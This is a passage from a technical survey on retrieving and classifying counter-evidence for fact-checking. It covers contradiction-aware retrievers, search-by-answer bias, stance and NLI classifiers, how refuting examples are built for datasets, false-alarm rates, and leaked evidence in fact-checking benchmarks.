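*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to full document collections. It used six existing datasets that list, for each topic, the short claims a complete answer should cover and the documents that support each claim. A language model negated every claim and then edited the supporting documents to match, changing as little as possible. In one document, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" after an infection was changed to say that it "often remains elevated". This produced 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents.

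They then searched with the original topics and compared the two scores within each pair. The table shows how often the original document scored higher. A retriever that can't distinguish the versions would score the original higher about 50% of the time.

| Retriever | Edits changing under 2% of the text | All edits |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 58.1% | 56.0% |
| Jina embeddings v5 | 56.3% | 52.2% |

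BM25 separates the versions far better, but it does so by ranking the contradicting document lower. It scores documents by counting query words and adjusting for length, regardless of which version is true, so the edits must usually have removed words that the topic contained or made the document longer. For someone looking for the contradicting version, the dense retrievers do better, since they rank either version first about equally often. The queries were neutral topics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a query worded like the negated claim would make BM25 rank the contradicting version higher. That seems likely where the negative wording is predictable. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026), for instance, describes a separate BM25 search for contradictions in the medical literature, on the grounds that exact matching catches phrases such as "no evidence of".

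Abrishamchian and colleagues also measured how many of the original and negated claims combined were covered by the top 20 results. Coverage fell by 21% to 24% relative to each retriever's original score, with little difference between BM25 and the dense retrievers. Some of the fall was unavoidable because 20 results now had to cover up to twice as many claims.

The edits are not perfect either. Two people checked 120 pairs. One judged that the edited document had stopped supporting the original claim in 58% of cases, and the other in 88%. Edited documents that still partly support the original claim would make any retriever look closer to chance. BM25's figures also come from fewer pairs, about 29,000 against 47,000 for Qwen3, because a pair was counted only if both versions appeared in the top 1,000.

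### Search-by-answer bias: ranking the familiar answer first

A retriever built on a language model inherits some of that model's knowledge. Given a question, it may in effect predict the answer and retrieve passages that contain the prediction. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers for this bias, using 1,000 simple facts for each.

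One question asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy, an Indian politician. The experimenters first measured how likely the retriever's underlying model found each of two answers, with no passages in view:

x = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

They kept only cases where x was positive, meaning that the model favored the standard answer. In the first test, they gave the retriever two one-sentence passages, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both address the question in the same words, so a retriever that matched only the person and the relation would not favor either. In the second test, the India passage was instead a sentence stating only that Roy died there, so only the Bulgaria passage answered the question.

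| Retriever | Familiar answer ranked first, both passages on the question (unbiased: 50%) | Familiar answer ranked first, passage off the question (ideal: 0%) | Correlation of x with score gap, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% | 0.21 |
| Spider | 66.9% | 40.6% | 0.29 |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% | 0.29 |
| Spider-NQ | 75.0% | 42.5% | 0.41 |
| Spider-Trivia | 75.5% | 39.8% | 0.48 |
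| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% | 0.52 |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% | 0.47 |

The more strongly the model favored an answer, the further ahead the retriever put the passage containing it. The three largest retrievers had the strongest preference for such passages, so better models may make the problem worse.

Roy really is Indian, so a retriever that avoids false passages about Roy's nationality could be working as intended. To rule out this justification, Avigad and colleagues ran another test on questions with several correct answers, searching a natural collection of passages. Every retriever they evaluated ranked evidence for the answer its model had already learned above evidence for equally correct answers it hadn't learned.

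Qwen3-Embedding-8B favored the familiar version 94.6% of the time in one of these 2026 studies and 56.0% in the other. Differences in the passages probably explain most of the gap. A country's name makes up much of the meaning of a six-word sentence, but editing one sentence in a full document barely changes the document's vector. Many of the edited claims are also details that no model would have memorized. The bias may therefore matter most for short passages and well-known facts, where the answering model and the retriever are also likely to share a popular mistake, though neither study tested this. The obvious thing to try is adding the rival answer to the query when someone can name one.

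### Counterarguments: similar topic, opposite stance

Work on retrievers that look for opposing text began with debate arguments. Wachsmuth, Syed and Stein (2018), in *Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge*, proposed that the best counterargument addresses the same points as the argument but takes the opposite stance. Their data came from idebate.org, where people write paired points and replies. Shi, Cao and Nguyen (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Similarity and Dissimilarity in Best Counter Argument Retrieval*, give an example in which the argument is that a ban on smoking in enclosed public places would be hard to enforce. The reply is that three months after Scotland's ban began, about 99% of premises there were following the law.

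The 2018 method splits an argument into its conclusion and its premises and measures how similar a candidate is to each, once by shared words (w) and once by word embeddings (e). It then adds up the similarities and subtracts a little. The version for searching the whole collection was

score = 0.9 (w₊ + e₊) − 0.1 (w↑ + e↑)

where ₊ means the sum of the similarities to the conclusion and the premises, and ↑ means the larger of the two. With no information about topic or stance, this put the right counterargument first for 32.4% of arguments when every argument in the test set was a candidate. Word similarity alone managed 28.6%.

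The subtracted part is supposed to capture disagreement, but it added only 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points to accuracy across six versions of the task on the validation data, according to the supplement to *Retrieval of the Best Counterargument without Prior Topic Knowledge*. The method's best-known result, 60% accuracy, used no subtraction. In that version, the candidates were about eight arguments from the same debate that the experimenters already knew to be on the opposing side. When the candidates included arguments from both sides of the debate, accuracy fell to 44.9%.

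Subtracting the larger similarity mostly favors candidates that resemble both parts of the argument instead of just one. No part of the formula measures stance directly. The method works as well as it does because people on a debating site reply point by point and reuse each other's words. A clinical trial report, such as the one for VITAL, the large trial of vitamin D and fractures, isn't written as a reply to a web page and doesn't reuse its wording.

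Shi and colleagues replaced the hand-set weights with a neural network with one output for similarity and another for dissimilarity. The network ranked the right counterargument first 48.9% of the time.

### SparseCL: looking for a difference in a few dimensions

*SparseCL* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) starts from a limit of cosine similarity. Training cannot pull contradictions close to a claim while keeping the claim's paraphrases far away. Suppose training has given a claim a cosine of 0.95 with a passage that contradicts it. A paraphrase of the claim contradicts the same passage, so it also has a cosine of 0.95 with that passage. The claim and its paraphrase must then have a cosine of at least 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.81, with each other.

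Their alternative is to look at the difference between two vectors. If each dimension stood for one element of meaning, a claim and its contradiction would agree on nearly all of them and differ sharply on a few. Mathematicians call a vector with only a few large entries sparse. The Hoyer score measures this for two vectors h₁ and h₂ with d dimensions:

Hoyer(h₁, h₂) = (√d − ‖h₁ − h₂‖₁ / ‖h₁ − h₂‖₂) / (√d − 1)

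Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score is 1 when the vectors differ in a single dimension and 0 when they differ equally in all of them.

For example, a claim could have the vector (5, 2, 4, 1), passage A the vector (5, 2, 1, 5), and passage B the vector (4, 3, 3, 2). The vectors have four dimensions, so √d is 2.

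The claim minus A is (0, 0, 3, −4). The absolute values sum to 7, and the square root of 9 + 16 is 5. Their ratio is 7 / 5 = 1.4, and the Hoyer score is (2 − 1.4) / (2 − 1) = 0.6.

The claim minus B is (1, −1, 1, −1). Its absolute values sum to 4, and the square root of its summed squares is 2. The ratio of the two is 2, so the Hoyer score is 0.

B is closer to the claim, with a cosine of 0.96 against 0.76 for A, so an ordinary search would rank B first. SparseCL ranks passages by the sum

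cosine similarity + α × Hoyer score

With α set to 1, A scores 1.36 and B scores 0.96, so A now ranks above B. With α at 0.1, B would still rank first. Xu and colleagues chose α separately for each model and dataset, with values ranging from 0.12 to 5.44. The cosine term keeps the results on topic, and the Hoyer term favors passages that disagree.

This example uses one set of vectors for both terms, but the real system uses two models. An ordinary embedding model supplies the cosine, and a second model, trained to give contradictions a high Hoyer score and paraphrases a low one, supplies the sparsity. The training is necessary because, in an ordinary embedding model, the median Hoyer score was 0.21 for contradictions, paraphrases and random pairs alike. After training, it was 0.63 for contradictions, 0.28 for paraphrases and still 0.21 for random pairs.

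The table shows NDCG@10 scores for three embedding models before and after adding the Hoyer term. The scores range from 0 to 1 and give more weight to correct passages near the top of the first ten.

| Embedding model | Arguana (debate arguments) | MS MARCO (synthetic) | HotpotQA (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 0.658 → 0.704 | 0.600 → 0.909 | 0.595 → 0.967 |
| UAE | 0.683 → 0.732 | 0.597 → 0.902 | 0.587 → 0.955 |
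| GTE | 0.725 → 0.797 | 0.603 → 0.953 | 0.597 → 0.977 |

The large gains are all on synthetic data. For each passage in those two collections, GPT-4 wrote three paraphrases and three contradictions, and the test was to find the contradictions using a paraphrase as the query. GPT-4 was told to keep the length and style of the original, so the contradictions follow it phrase by phrase. For example, the contradiction of a passage about ice hockey describes a non-contact sport played on grass, in which players kick a soft leather ball. Real counter-evidence seldom matches a passage so closely. The training data came from the same process, so the model may also have learned how GPT-4 contradicts things. On Arguana, which uses the human-written arguments from idebate.org, the gains were much smaller, between 0.046 and 0.072.

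In a further, more persuasive experiment on Arguana, Xu and colleagues added paraphrases of each argument to the collection, to imitate a corpus where many pages say the same thing. A BGE model fine-tuned in the usual way scored 0.471 at finding the counterargument with one paraphrase per argument, but 0.228 with three, because the paraphrases took the top places. With the Hoyer term, the scores were 0.619 and 0.615. This test is close to the case of thirty agreeing pages and three opposing ones, although GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases.

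SparseCL is also fast, scoring 100 passages in about 3 milliseconds, compared with almost a second for a small cross-encoder. To save time on a large collection, the system first takes the 1,000 passages with the highest cosine similarity to the query and applies the full score only to those, so it may miss counter-evidence worded quite differently. The method also assumes that a contradiction exists, so it always ranks some passage first, even if none contradicts the query.

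The same score can also be used to remove contradictions. When Xu and colleagues added contradictions written by GPT-4 to a HotpotQA collection, these made up 44% of what an ordinary search returned. Deleting the three highest-scoring passages for each document known to be true cut their share to 2%. The method doesn't identify which side of a contradiction is right, so a careless user could remove the counter-evidence instead.

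### Retrievers that follow an instruction to find opposition

Many newer embedding models accept an instruction along with the query, so one could ask for arguments against a claim. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested this in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*. For each claim, they counted the opposing arguments in the collection, took that many of the top results, and checked each one's topic and stance. The results below are for Qwen3-Embedding-8B, instructed to find opposing arguments, on 71 claims that were not in its training data.

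| Set-up | Opposes the claim | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 55.9% | 43.0% |
| As released, plus reranker | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 93.4% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned, plus reranker | 59.1% | 40.6% |
| Fine-tuned on mixed data with rewritten arguments | 93.9% | 2.6% |

As released, the model retrieved passages on the right topic, but the instruction had little effect. Adding an off-the-shelf reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, made the results slightly worse. When the reranker ran after the fine-tuned model, it undid most of the improvement from fine-tuning. Anyone who trains a retriever for stance should therefore check how the next component changes its ranking.

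After fine-tuning, the model could distinguish an argument with the requested stance from one with the opposite stance on the same claim. But it also gave more weight to words like "refuting" and less to the claim itself, and more often returned arguments against something else. Sparacino and colleagues call this topical collapse. On a set of arguments written by GPT-5, the share with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

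To fix this, they mixed in training examples where the wrong argument was on another topic. They also replaced half of the same-topic wrong examples with versions of the right argument, which a language model had rewritten to keep the facts but remove their connection to the claim. Negating an argument would often have made it false, and an embedding model that has encoded the facts could then learn to detect false statements instead of opposing ones. SparseCL's synthetic contradictions could have the same problem.

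On a separate test of 750 claims, the two changes together lowered the share of wrong-topic results from 11.7% to 7.8%, and 84.5% of results had the right topic and stance. But when two smaller models learned to stay on topic from the mixed data, they went back to making many more stance errors.

Combining the fine-tuned model with BM25, given a small weight, helped with specialized vocabulary. On arguments about treatments for brain tumors, the share of correct results rose from 69.0% to 72.3%, but that collection covers only 14 claims. Giving BM25 more weight brought back more passages with the wrong stance. All of these collections consist of short arguments, each written for or against a particular claim. Finding a null result inside a long trial report is harder.

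Some contradictions contain no opposing language. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for retrieval that requires reasoning, includes a task in which the system is given a race car design and must find the rule that the design breaks. One design has a wheelbase shorter than the required minimum. A retriever can't find this conflict by looking for a "not" or an argumentative tone. The system has to read the design and the rule together and compare the two numbers.

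## Classifying passages as supporting, refuting or neutral

Even a retriever trained to find opposing text returns some passages that support the claim or merely share its topic. A stance classifier sorts them by estimating the probabilities that a passage supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral, which add up to 1. For the vitamin D claim and a sentence from the VITAL report, it might give 0.03 for supporting, 0.85 for refuting and 0.12 for neutral. Many datasets call the neutral label "not enough information". Most systems treat the task as natural language inference (NLI).

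An article can oppose something without refuting a specific claim about it. It may oppose vitamin D supplements because they cost money or because large doses are toxic, but neither point bears on whether they prevent fractures. The VITAL report is not for or against supplements in general, yet it refutes the claim as most people would read it. A classifier trained on opinions about topics could get both cases wrong. The Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition, used specific claims but had four labels, including separate ones for articles that report a claim neutrally and articles unrelated to it. The three-label scheme puts both under neutral.

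### From sentences to a verdict

The usual classifier is a modest-sized language model fine-tuned on thousands of labeled claim-passage pairs. Like a cross-encoder, it processes the claim and the passage together. The alternative is to prompt a large language model with the claim, the passage and a description of the labels.

Many NLI models were trained on single sentences, but a trial report has dozens. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used one model to select the sentences in an abstract that bear on the claim and a second to label the abstract from those sentences together. Giving the second model the whole abstract worked less well, probably because it had trouble finding the relevant part. *MultiVerS* (2021) went back to using full documents, with more training data.

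A system can also score each sentence separately and combine the scores. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, compared three ways of doing this with the five most relevant sentences from each source. The first uses only the top sentence. The second takes the highest support score and the highest refutation score from any of the five. The third multiplies each sentence's scores by its relevance R and adds them up:

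refutation total = R₁ × refute₁ + … + R₅ × refute₅

refutation share = refutation total / (support total + refutation total)

The verdict is "contradict" if the refutation share is at least 0.52, "support" if the support share is at least 0.52, and "not enough evidence" otherwise. On 166 claims set aside for tuning, this rule had a macro-F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.65 using the highest scores and 0.57 using the top sentence. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages it over the labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

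The rule leaves out the neutral scores so that four irrelevant sentences can't outweigh one relevant one. But none of the 166 tuning claims was neutral, so tuning didn't reveal a serious flaw. For one neutral claim in the main test, 97% of the weighted probability was neutral. The remaining 3% split 55 to 45 in favor of support, so the verdict was "support". The NLI model recognized only 5% of the neutral claims.

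The main test had 2,035 claims, and the correct label for 152 of them was "contradict". Three prompted language models read the same sentences.

| Verifier | Share of "contradict" claims found (recall) | Share of "contradict" verdicts that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| NLI model with the weighted rule | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 37% |
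| NLI model and Qwen3 8B both agree | 71% | 85% |

Much of the NLI model's poor precision comes from the combining rule. The test also exaggerates the gap, because all the "contradict" claims came from one dataset and all the neutral ones from another. On the first dataset alone, the NLI model was about as accurate as the language models (74% against 70% to 78%).

### Where the refuting examples come from

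A classifier needs many examples of passages that refute claims, and these are hard to collect because people mostly write down things they believe, and authors mostly cite papers that agree with them. Four widely used datasets solved this problem in different ways.

| Dataset | Claims | Source of refuting examples | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (2018) | 185,445 | People altered facts taken from Wikipedia | 0.68 |
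| SciFact (2020) | 1,409 | An expert negated claims drawn from scientific papers | 0.75 |
| Climate-FEVER (2020) | 1,535 | Real claims from the web, checked against Wikipedia | 0.33 |
| HealthVer (2021) | 1,855 | Real claims from web search results, checked against papers | 0.76 |

The agreement figures are three slightly different statistics, but on each of them 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

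For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write a claim from a Wikipedia sentence and then change it by negating it, swapping in another name or making it more general or specific. Other annotators looked for evidence for or against the resulting claim. Most of the writers struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the researchers redesigned the interface to highlight that word and discourage its use.

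SciFact starts from sentences in which one paper cites another. Annotators rewrote these as short claims, and the cited abstracts served as evidence. A cited paper usually supports the sentence that cites it, so an expert wrote the refuted claims by negating existing ones, taking care to avoid obvious negation words like "not".

The other two datasets use claims that people actually made. Sarrouti, Ben Abacha and colleagues built HealthVer (*Evidence-based Fact-Checking of Health-related Claims*, 2021) by entering 80 questions about COVID-19 into Bing, extracting claims from the results, and labeling 14,330 pairs of claims and statements from scientific abstracts. In *CLIMATE-FEVER* (2020), Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues collected equal numbers of candidate claims from scientifically informed and climate-skeptic sources, then had people label five Wikipedia sentences for each claim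 they kept. The evidence refuted 253 claims, and another 153, about 10%, had evidence on both sides. FEVER and SciFact contain no such disputed claims, although these are the ones for which a rater most needs to see both sides.

Altering claims takes little effort, so it remains common. *SciClaimHunt* (2025), with almost 109,000 claims, makes some of its refuted claims by changing the numbers and names in true ones.

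### Classifiers that ignore the evidence

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a classifier on FEVER's claims without showing it any evidence. It labeled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing, because the people who wrote the claims had left clues in the wording. About a fifth of FEVER's training claims are refuted, but the share is 83% among those containing "did not" and 88% among those containing "failed to".

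To remove the clues, Schuster and colleagues wrote a contrary version of both the claim and the evidence, and paired each claim with each piece of evidence, so that the words of the claim no longer give away the label. For example, the real evidence refutes the claim that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers, while an invented sentence saying that he "played for the Giants and no other team" supports it. The leading FEVER system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on the original pairs to 58.7% on the new ones, and a BERT classifier's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. Guessing would score 50%. Giving less weight to telltale phrases during training raised BERT's score only to 61.6%.

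A classifier that predicts refutation from negative words in the claim would be bad at finding counter-evidence. It could mark almost any passage as refuting a true statement such as "vitamin D failed to prevent fractures in VITAL", and miss real refutations of claims that contain no negative words.

Careful negation seems to make labels harder to guess from the claim alone. A claim-only model on SciFact scored 44.5%, a few points better than always choosing the most common label. Using real claims does not guarantee this. On HealthVer, a claim-only model reached 50.0%, against 80.7% with evidence. The effect was stronger on ClimateCheck, a set of climate claims from social media, where simple classifiers that read only the claim beat every system that retrieved evidence (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*).

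A different weakness of SciFact is that its neutral claims have no annotated evidence, as Kumar (2026) points out in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*. A classifier given only the annotated sentences can identify every neutral claim by its empty evidence field, and all of Kumar's fine-tuned models did so, with an F1 of 100% on that label. Their macro-F1 fell from between 86% and 88% to between 32% and 44% when they were tested on HealthVer, where neutral claims come with relevant but inconclusive evidence. The problem lies partly in how people use SciFact, since Wadden and colleagues avoided empty inputs by giving their classifier the sentences from the cited abstract that were most similar to the claim.

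### Scores then and now

The first systems did poorly. On FEVER, the first system labeled 50.9% of claims correctly, or 31.9% when it also had to find the right evidence. On SciFact, the first system's F1 was 46.5% when it had to search for the abstracts and 72.7% when it was given them. Diggelmann and colleagues trained a classifier on FEVER that scored 77.7% on FEVER and 38.8% on Climate-FEVER.

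Kumar gives more recent F1 scores for classifiers that receive the evidence and don't have to search for it.

| Model | SciFact, all labels | SciFact, refuting | HealthVer, all labels | HealthVer, refuting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 85.6% | 87.7% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 77.9% | 89.1% | 42.4% | 49.4% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on 1,008 examples | 88.4% | 78.6% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
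| BioLinkBERT, fine-tuned on 10,590 examples | – | – | 81.9% | 77.4% |

GPT-5 had the best refutation score on SciFact, where an expert wrote the refuted claims. On HealthVer's real claims, it answered "neutral" far too often and recognized only 8.8% of the supporting passages. Kumar ran it with minimal reasoning, so the table probably understates its ability, and newer models may do better still. A small model with ten times as much training data had the best HealthVer score, only slightly higher than the 79.6% that Sarrouti and colleagues reported in 2021.

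Classifiers also do worst on refuting passages when applied to a new dataset. When Kumar tested the BioLinkBERT model from the last row on SciFact, its F1 was 77.9% for supporting passages and 29.1% for refuting ones. Anyone building a counter-evidence search should test the classifier on refuting passages from the field where it will be used, since an average over all three labels can hide poor performance on them.

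Classifying passages is much harder when the system must also find them. The best systems Usmanova and colleagues tested reached a macro-F1 of 70% on SciFact and an accuracy of 45% on Climate-FEVER. Giving two Llama models the correct evidence instead of what they had retrieved raised their accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points across four datasets. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports 95.2% on FEVER, but it merges "refuted" with "not enough information", so the figure doesn't show how well the system recognizes refutation.

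### Why a good classifier raises so many false alarms

Test sets contain many refuting examples, which make up a third of the claims in FEVER's test set, but most passages returned by a search of a real corpus don't refute anything. *SciFact-Open* (2022) defines its task more realistically, counting every abstract in the corpus that has no evidence for or against the claim as neutral.

Suppose a search returns 1,000 passages and 10 of them refute the claim. The classifier has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the passages that refute the claim. Its specificity is 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 95% of those that don't. It will then flag

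- 10 × 0.90 = 9 passages that refute the claim
- 990 × 0.05 = 49.5, or about 50, passages that don't

Precision is 9 / (9 + 49.5), or about 15%. A rater shown three randomly chosen flagged passages would more often than not see no real counter-evidence. On a test set where a third of the passages refute the claim, the same classifier's precision would be 90%. If the claim is true and no document refutes it, every flag is a false alarm.

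The same arithmetic applies to Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues' results. Qwen3 8B's "contradict" verdicts were right 77% of the time when 7.5% of the claims were contradicted, which works out to a wrong "contradict" verdict on about 2% of the other claims. With the same error rates, if 10 of 1,000 passages were refuting, it would flag 8 of them and about 19 others, for a precision of about 30%.

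One way to reduce false alarms is to raise the refutation probability required to flag a passage. The second row below repeats the example above. The other figures are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Refuting passages found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 198 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 95% | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% |
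| 0.8 | 70% | 99% | 7 | 3 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 99.8% | 5 | 5 | 2 | 72% |

The best threshold depends on how the results will be used. If a rater will see two or three passages, the threshold in the last row works well, since most of the passages shown will actually refute the claim and five refuting passages are more than enough. But a high threshold keeps the passages with the plainest wording, which may not have the strongest evidence. If a slower and more accurate model will check every flagged passage, a low threshold makes more sense.

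Requiring two classifiers to agree works somewhat like raising the threshold. In the experiment by Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues, requiring the NLI model to agree with Qwen3's "contradict" verdicts raised their precision from 77% to 85% and cut recall from 80% to 71%. The gain is small because the NLI model flagged so many claims that its agreement was only weak evidence that a verdict was correct.

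Better retrieval also improves precision. If the 10 refuting passages were among 100 results instead of 1,000, the classifier in the example would flag 9 of them and about 5 others, and precision would rise to 67%.

### Passages that don't fit the labels

Changing one number in a passage can turn it from supporting a claim to refuting it. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) introduced VitaminC, a dataset of Wikipedia sentences from before and after an edit, so a classifier can be tested on one claim with two nearly identical passages. In its test data, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) counts 5,227 pairs in which the claim stays the same and the label flips only because a number in the evidence changed. In other cases a different number doesn't matter, so a classifier has to judge how much precision the claim implies. One claim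 in Climate-FEVER is that the loss of Greenland's ice sheet would raise the oceans by six meters, and the climate scientists who labeled it accepted a passage with a slightly different figure as support.

Models can also misread the direction of a comparison. One SciFact claim says that male prisoners are ten times as likely as female prisoners to harm themselves, but the evidence shows the reverse. GPT-4o classified this pair correctly, while Kumar's fine-tuned Mistral-7B did not, apparently because it matched the "ten times" and missed the reversal.

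Hedged claims are difficult to refute. Many of the claims Sarrouti and colleagues found online were worded like "social distancing measures could be effective", and a single study that finds no effect doesn't contradict "could". Findings can be uncertain too. *Fracture prevention with vitamin D supplementation*, a review, found no benefit of high doses for hip fractures in the general population. The risk was 1.04 times that of the comparison group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.72 to 1.50. This gives some reason to doubt that high doses prevent hip fractures, but it is also compatible with a sizable benefit, so "refuting" is too strong a label. Labelling the result "neutral" would drop it from the results shown.

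The same review found that high doses cut hip fractures by 28% among people living in institutions. A sentence that reports both results supports the claim for one group and casts doubt on it for another, but a classifier can give it only one label. Similarly, a classifier would reasonably label the nursing-home trial of calcium with vitamin D as supporting and VITAL as refuting. A rater who saw only those labels would think the trials disagree, although they tested different treatments in different people.

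None of the four datasets has a label for a passage that narrows a claim without overturning it. A language model could be prompted to list the people, dose and outcome in the claim and in the passage before choosing a label, so that the rater could see where they differ. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues told their models to watch for numbers, conditions and qualifiers, but didn't test how much that instruction helped.

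Dataset labels can blur such differences too. HealthVer includes the claim that vitamin D lowers the risk of COVID-19. The evidence labeled as refuting it is a comparison of 51 countries that found no correlation between vitamin D levels and rates of recovery or death. A reader who takes "risk of COVID-19" to mean the risk of catching it would say this evidence answers a different question.

Evidence for a claim can go out of date. Schuster and colleagues give the example "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true of the tennis player until July 2019. An older page supports the claim and a newer one refutes it, and a classifier that sees one page at a time will label both correctly. Training on their VitaminC dataset teaches a model to follow the passage it is given, even if that passage is out of date. The system therefore has to keep each passage's date and show it to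 the rater.

People disagree about many of these cases, most often over whether a passage refutes a claim or just doesn't settle it. When Usmanova and colleagues had two people relabel a sample of the systems' errors, agreement between the two was only 0.55. Sarrouti and colleagues describe a claim that COVID-19 cases drop in warm weather, "but not much", paired with a finding of 13 to 17 fewer cases a day for each degree of warming. They suggest annotators might choose any of the three labels, depending on how many cases they count as "much".

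Under FEVER's guidelines, annotators who are in doubt should lean toward "not enough information". For example, they should not treat a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer as refuting "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. That is sensible for a dataset of proofs, but the sentence still gives a reason to doubt the claim, and a rater would want to see it. A classifier trained on FEVER's labels may discard passages like this one, so a counter-evidence search that uses one should probably keep neutral passages with a fairly high refutation score for a second look.

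## What it means when a search finds no counter-evidence

A search can complete every step described so far and still find no counter-evidence to show the rater. The claim may be true, it may be false in a way that no document addresses, or the retriever or classifier may have missed the counter-evidence. How much an empty result should reassure the rater depends on how often the search finds counter-evidence against false claims.

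### How fact-checkers refute claims that no document contradicts

*Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) compares automated fact-checking with the work of professionals. Its main example is the claim that making COVID-19 vaccines could kill half a million sharks. As with GopherCite's answer about Red Bull, no page was likely to deny this claim before anyone had checked it. Fact-checkers instead looked for the reasoning behind the claim. They found that it assumed the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks, and refuted it by showing that this assumption was false.

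Global counter-evidence, as Glockner and colleagues define it, rules out the claim itself. For example, official statistics might contradict a claim about incomes, and a search based on the claim's wording has a fair chance of finding them. Local counter-evidence undermines only the claimant's reasons, so only someone who knows those reasons can use it. One false claim, for instance, described a Dutch protest against gas extraction as a protest against COVID-19 measures. An accurate report of the gas protest refutes the claim only if both are about the same event, and their wording can't establish that.

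To see how common each situation is, they took 100 claims that the American fact-checking organizations PolitiFact and Snopes had rated false or mostly false. They read the full fact-checking article for each claim and set aside 25 that depended on things like manipulated images or scam websites.

| How fact-checkers refuted the claim | Claims | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Showed that the claimant's reasoning was wrong | 35 | 47% |
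| Found evidence against the claim itself | 20 | 27% |
| Traced the claim to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 | 19% |
| Found no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 | 7% |
| Relied on experts' statements | 1 | 1% |

You can't tell from a claim's wording which method will work. Fact-checkers refuted the claim that 55% of women in Morocco are illiterate by tracing it to a decade-old document from USAID, the American aid agency. They couldn't use official statistics, the obvious source for such a figure, because no comparable ones existed.

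These were rumors that journalists thought worth checking, and a model's mistakes may be different. Ordinary documents are more likely to contradict a wrong date or dose than to contradict a rumor. A model that cites a page also names a source for its claim, which people who spread rumors often don't do. Even when a search finds no opposing passages, a system can check whether the cited page is satirical, out of date or misread. Discrediting the page may not refute the claim, though, since the model may have found the page after settling on its answer.

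### When the evidence comes from the fact-check

Once fact-checkers publish an article about a claim, a search can easily find it as counter-evidence. A rater should see that article, but its existence makes it harder to use already-checked claims to estimate how well a search will handle new ones. Glockner and colleagues therefore require the evidence in a dataset to be sufficient, meaning that a person could justify the verdict from it, and unleaked, meaning that it contains no information that existed only after someone had checked the claim.

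The survey covered 16 datasets. Six, including SciFact, had no real misinformation, because their makers had generated or reworded the false claims. None of the other ten had evidence that was both sufficient and unleaked. Two used fact-checking articles as evidence, which made it sufficient but leaked. Five, including Climate-FEVER and HealthVer, had unleaked evidence that often covered only part of a claim or didn't justify the verdict. The evidence in the remaining three was both leaked and insufficient.

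One of those three is MultiFC, a large collection of fact-checked claims with snippets from Google searches. An automatic check found leaked evidence for 69.7% of MultiFC's 16,244 false claims. The true share is higher, since Glockner and colleagues read the evidence for 100 false claims that had passed this check and found leaks for 32. Only 15 of the 100 had any refuting evidence that did not come from a fact-check. The search had found supporting evidence for 40 of the 100, and for 35 of those, that evidence was itself misinformation.

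They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict PolitiFact's verdicts from the snippets alone, without the claims. It was right for 59.2% of the claims with leaked evidence and 23.0% of the others. Adding the claims raised these figures only to 59.3% and 25.9%. The gap was smaller for Snopes, at 67.6% against 53.7%, and harder to interpret because most Snopes claims are labeled "false". Testing the model on the same claims, once with leaked evidence and once with unleaked evidence, confirmed that it relied on the leaks.

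### AVeriTeC: questions, answers and a date limit

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) responded to these criticisms with a dataset of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organizations. One annotator rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. A second breaks the fact-check into questions and answers them from web pages published before the claim, without using the fact-checking article as evidence. A third gives a verdict based only on the claim and these questions and answers. If the second and third annotators disagree, new annotators repeat the work, and if they disagree too, the researchers drop the claim.

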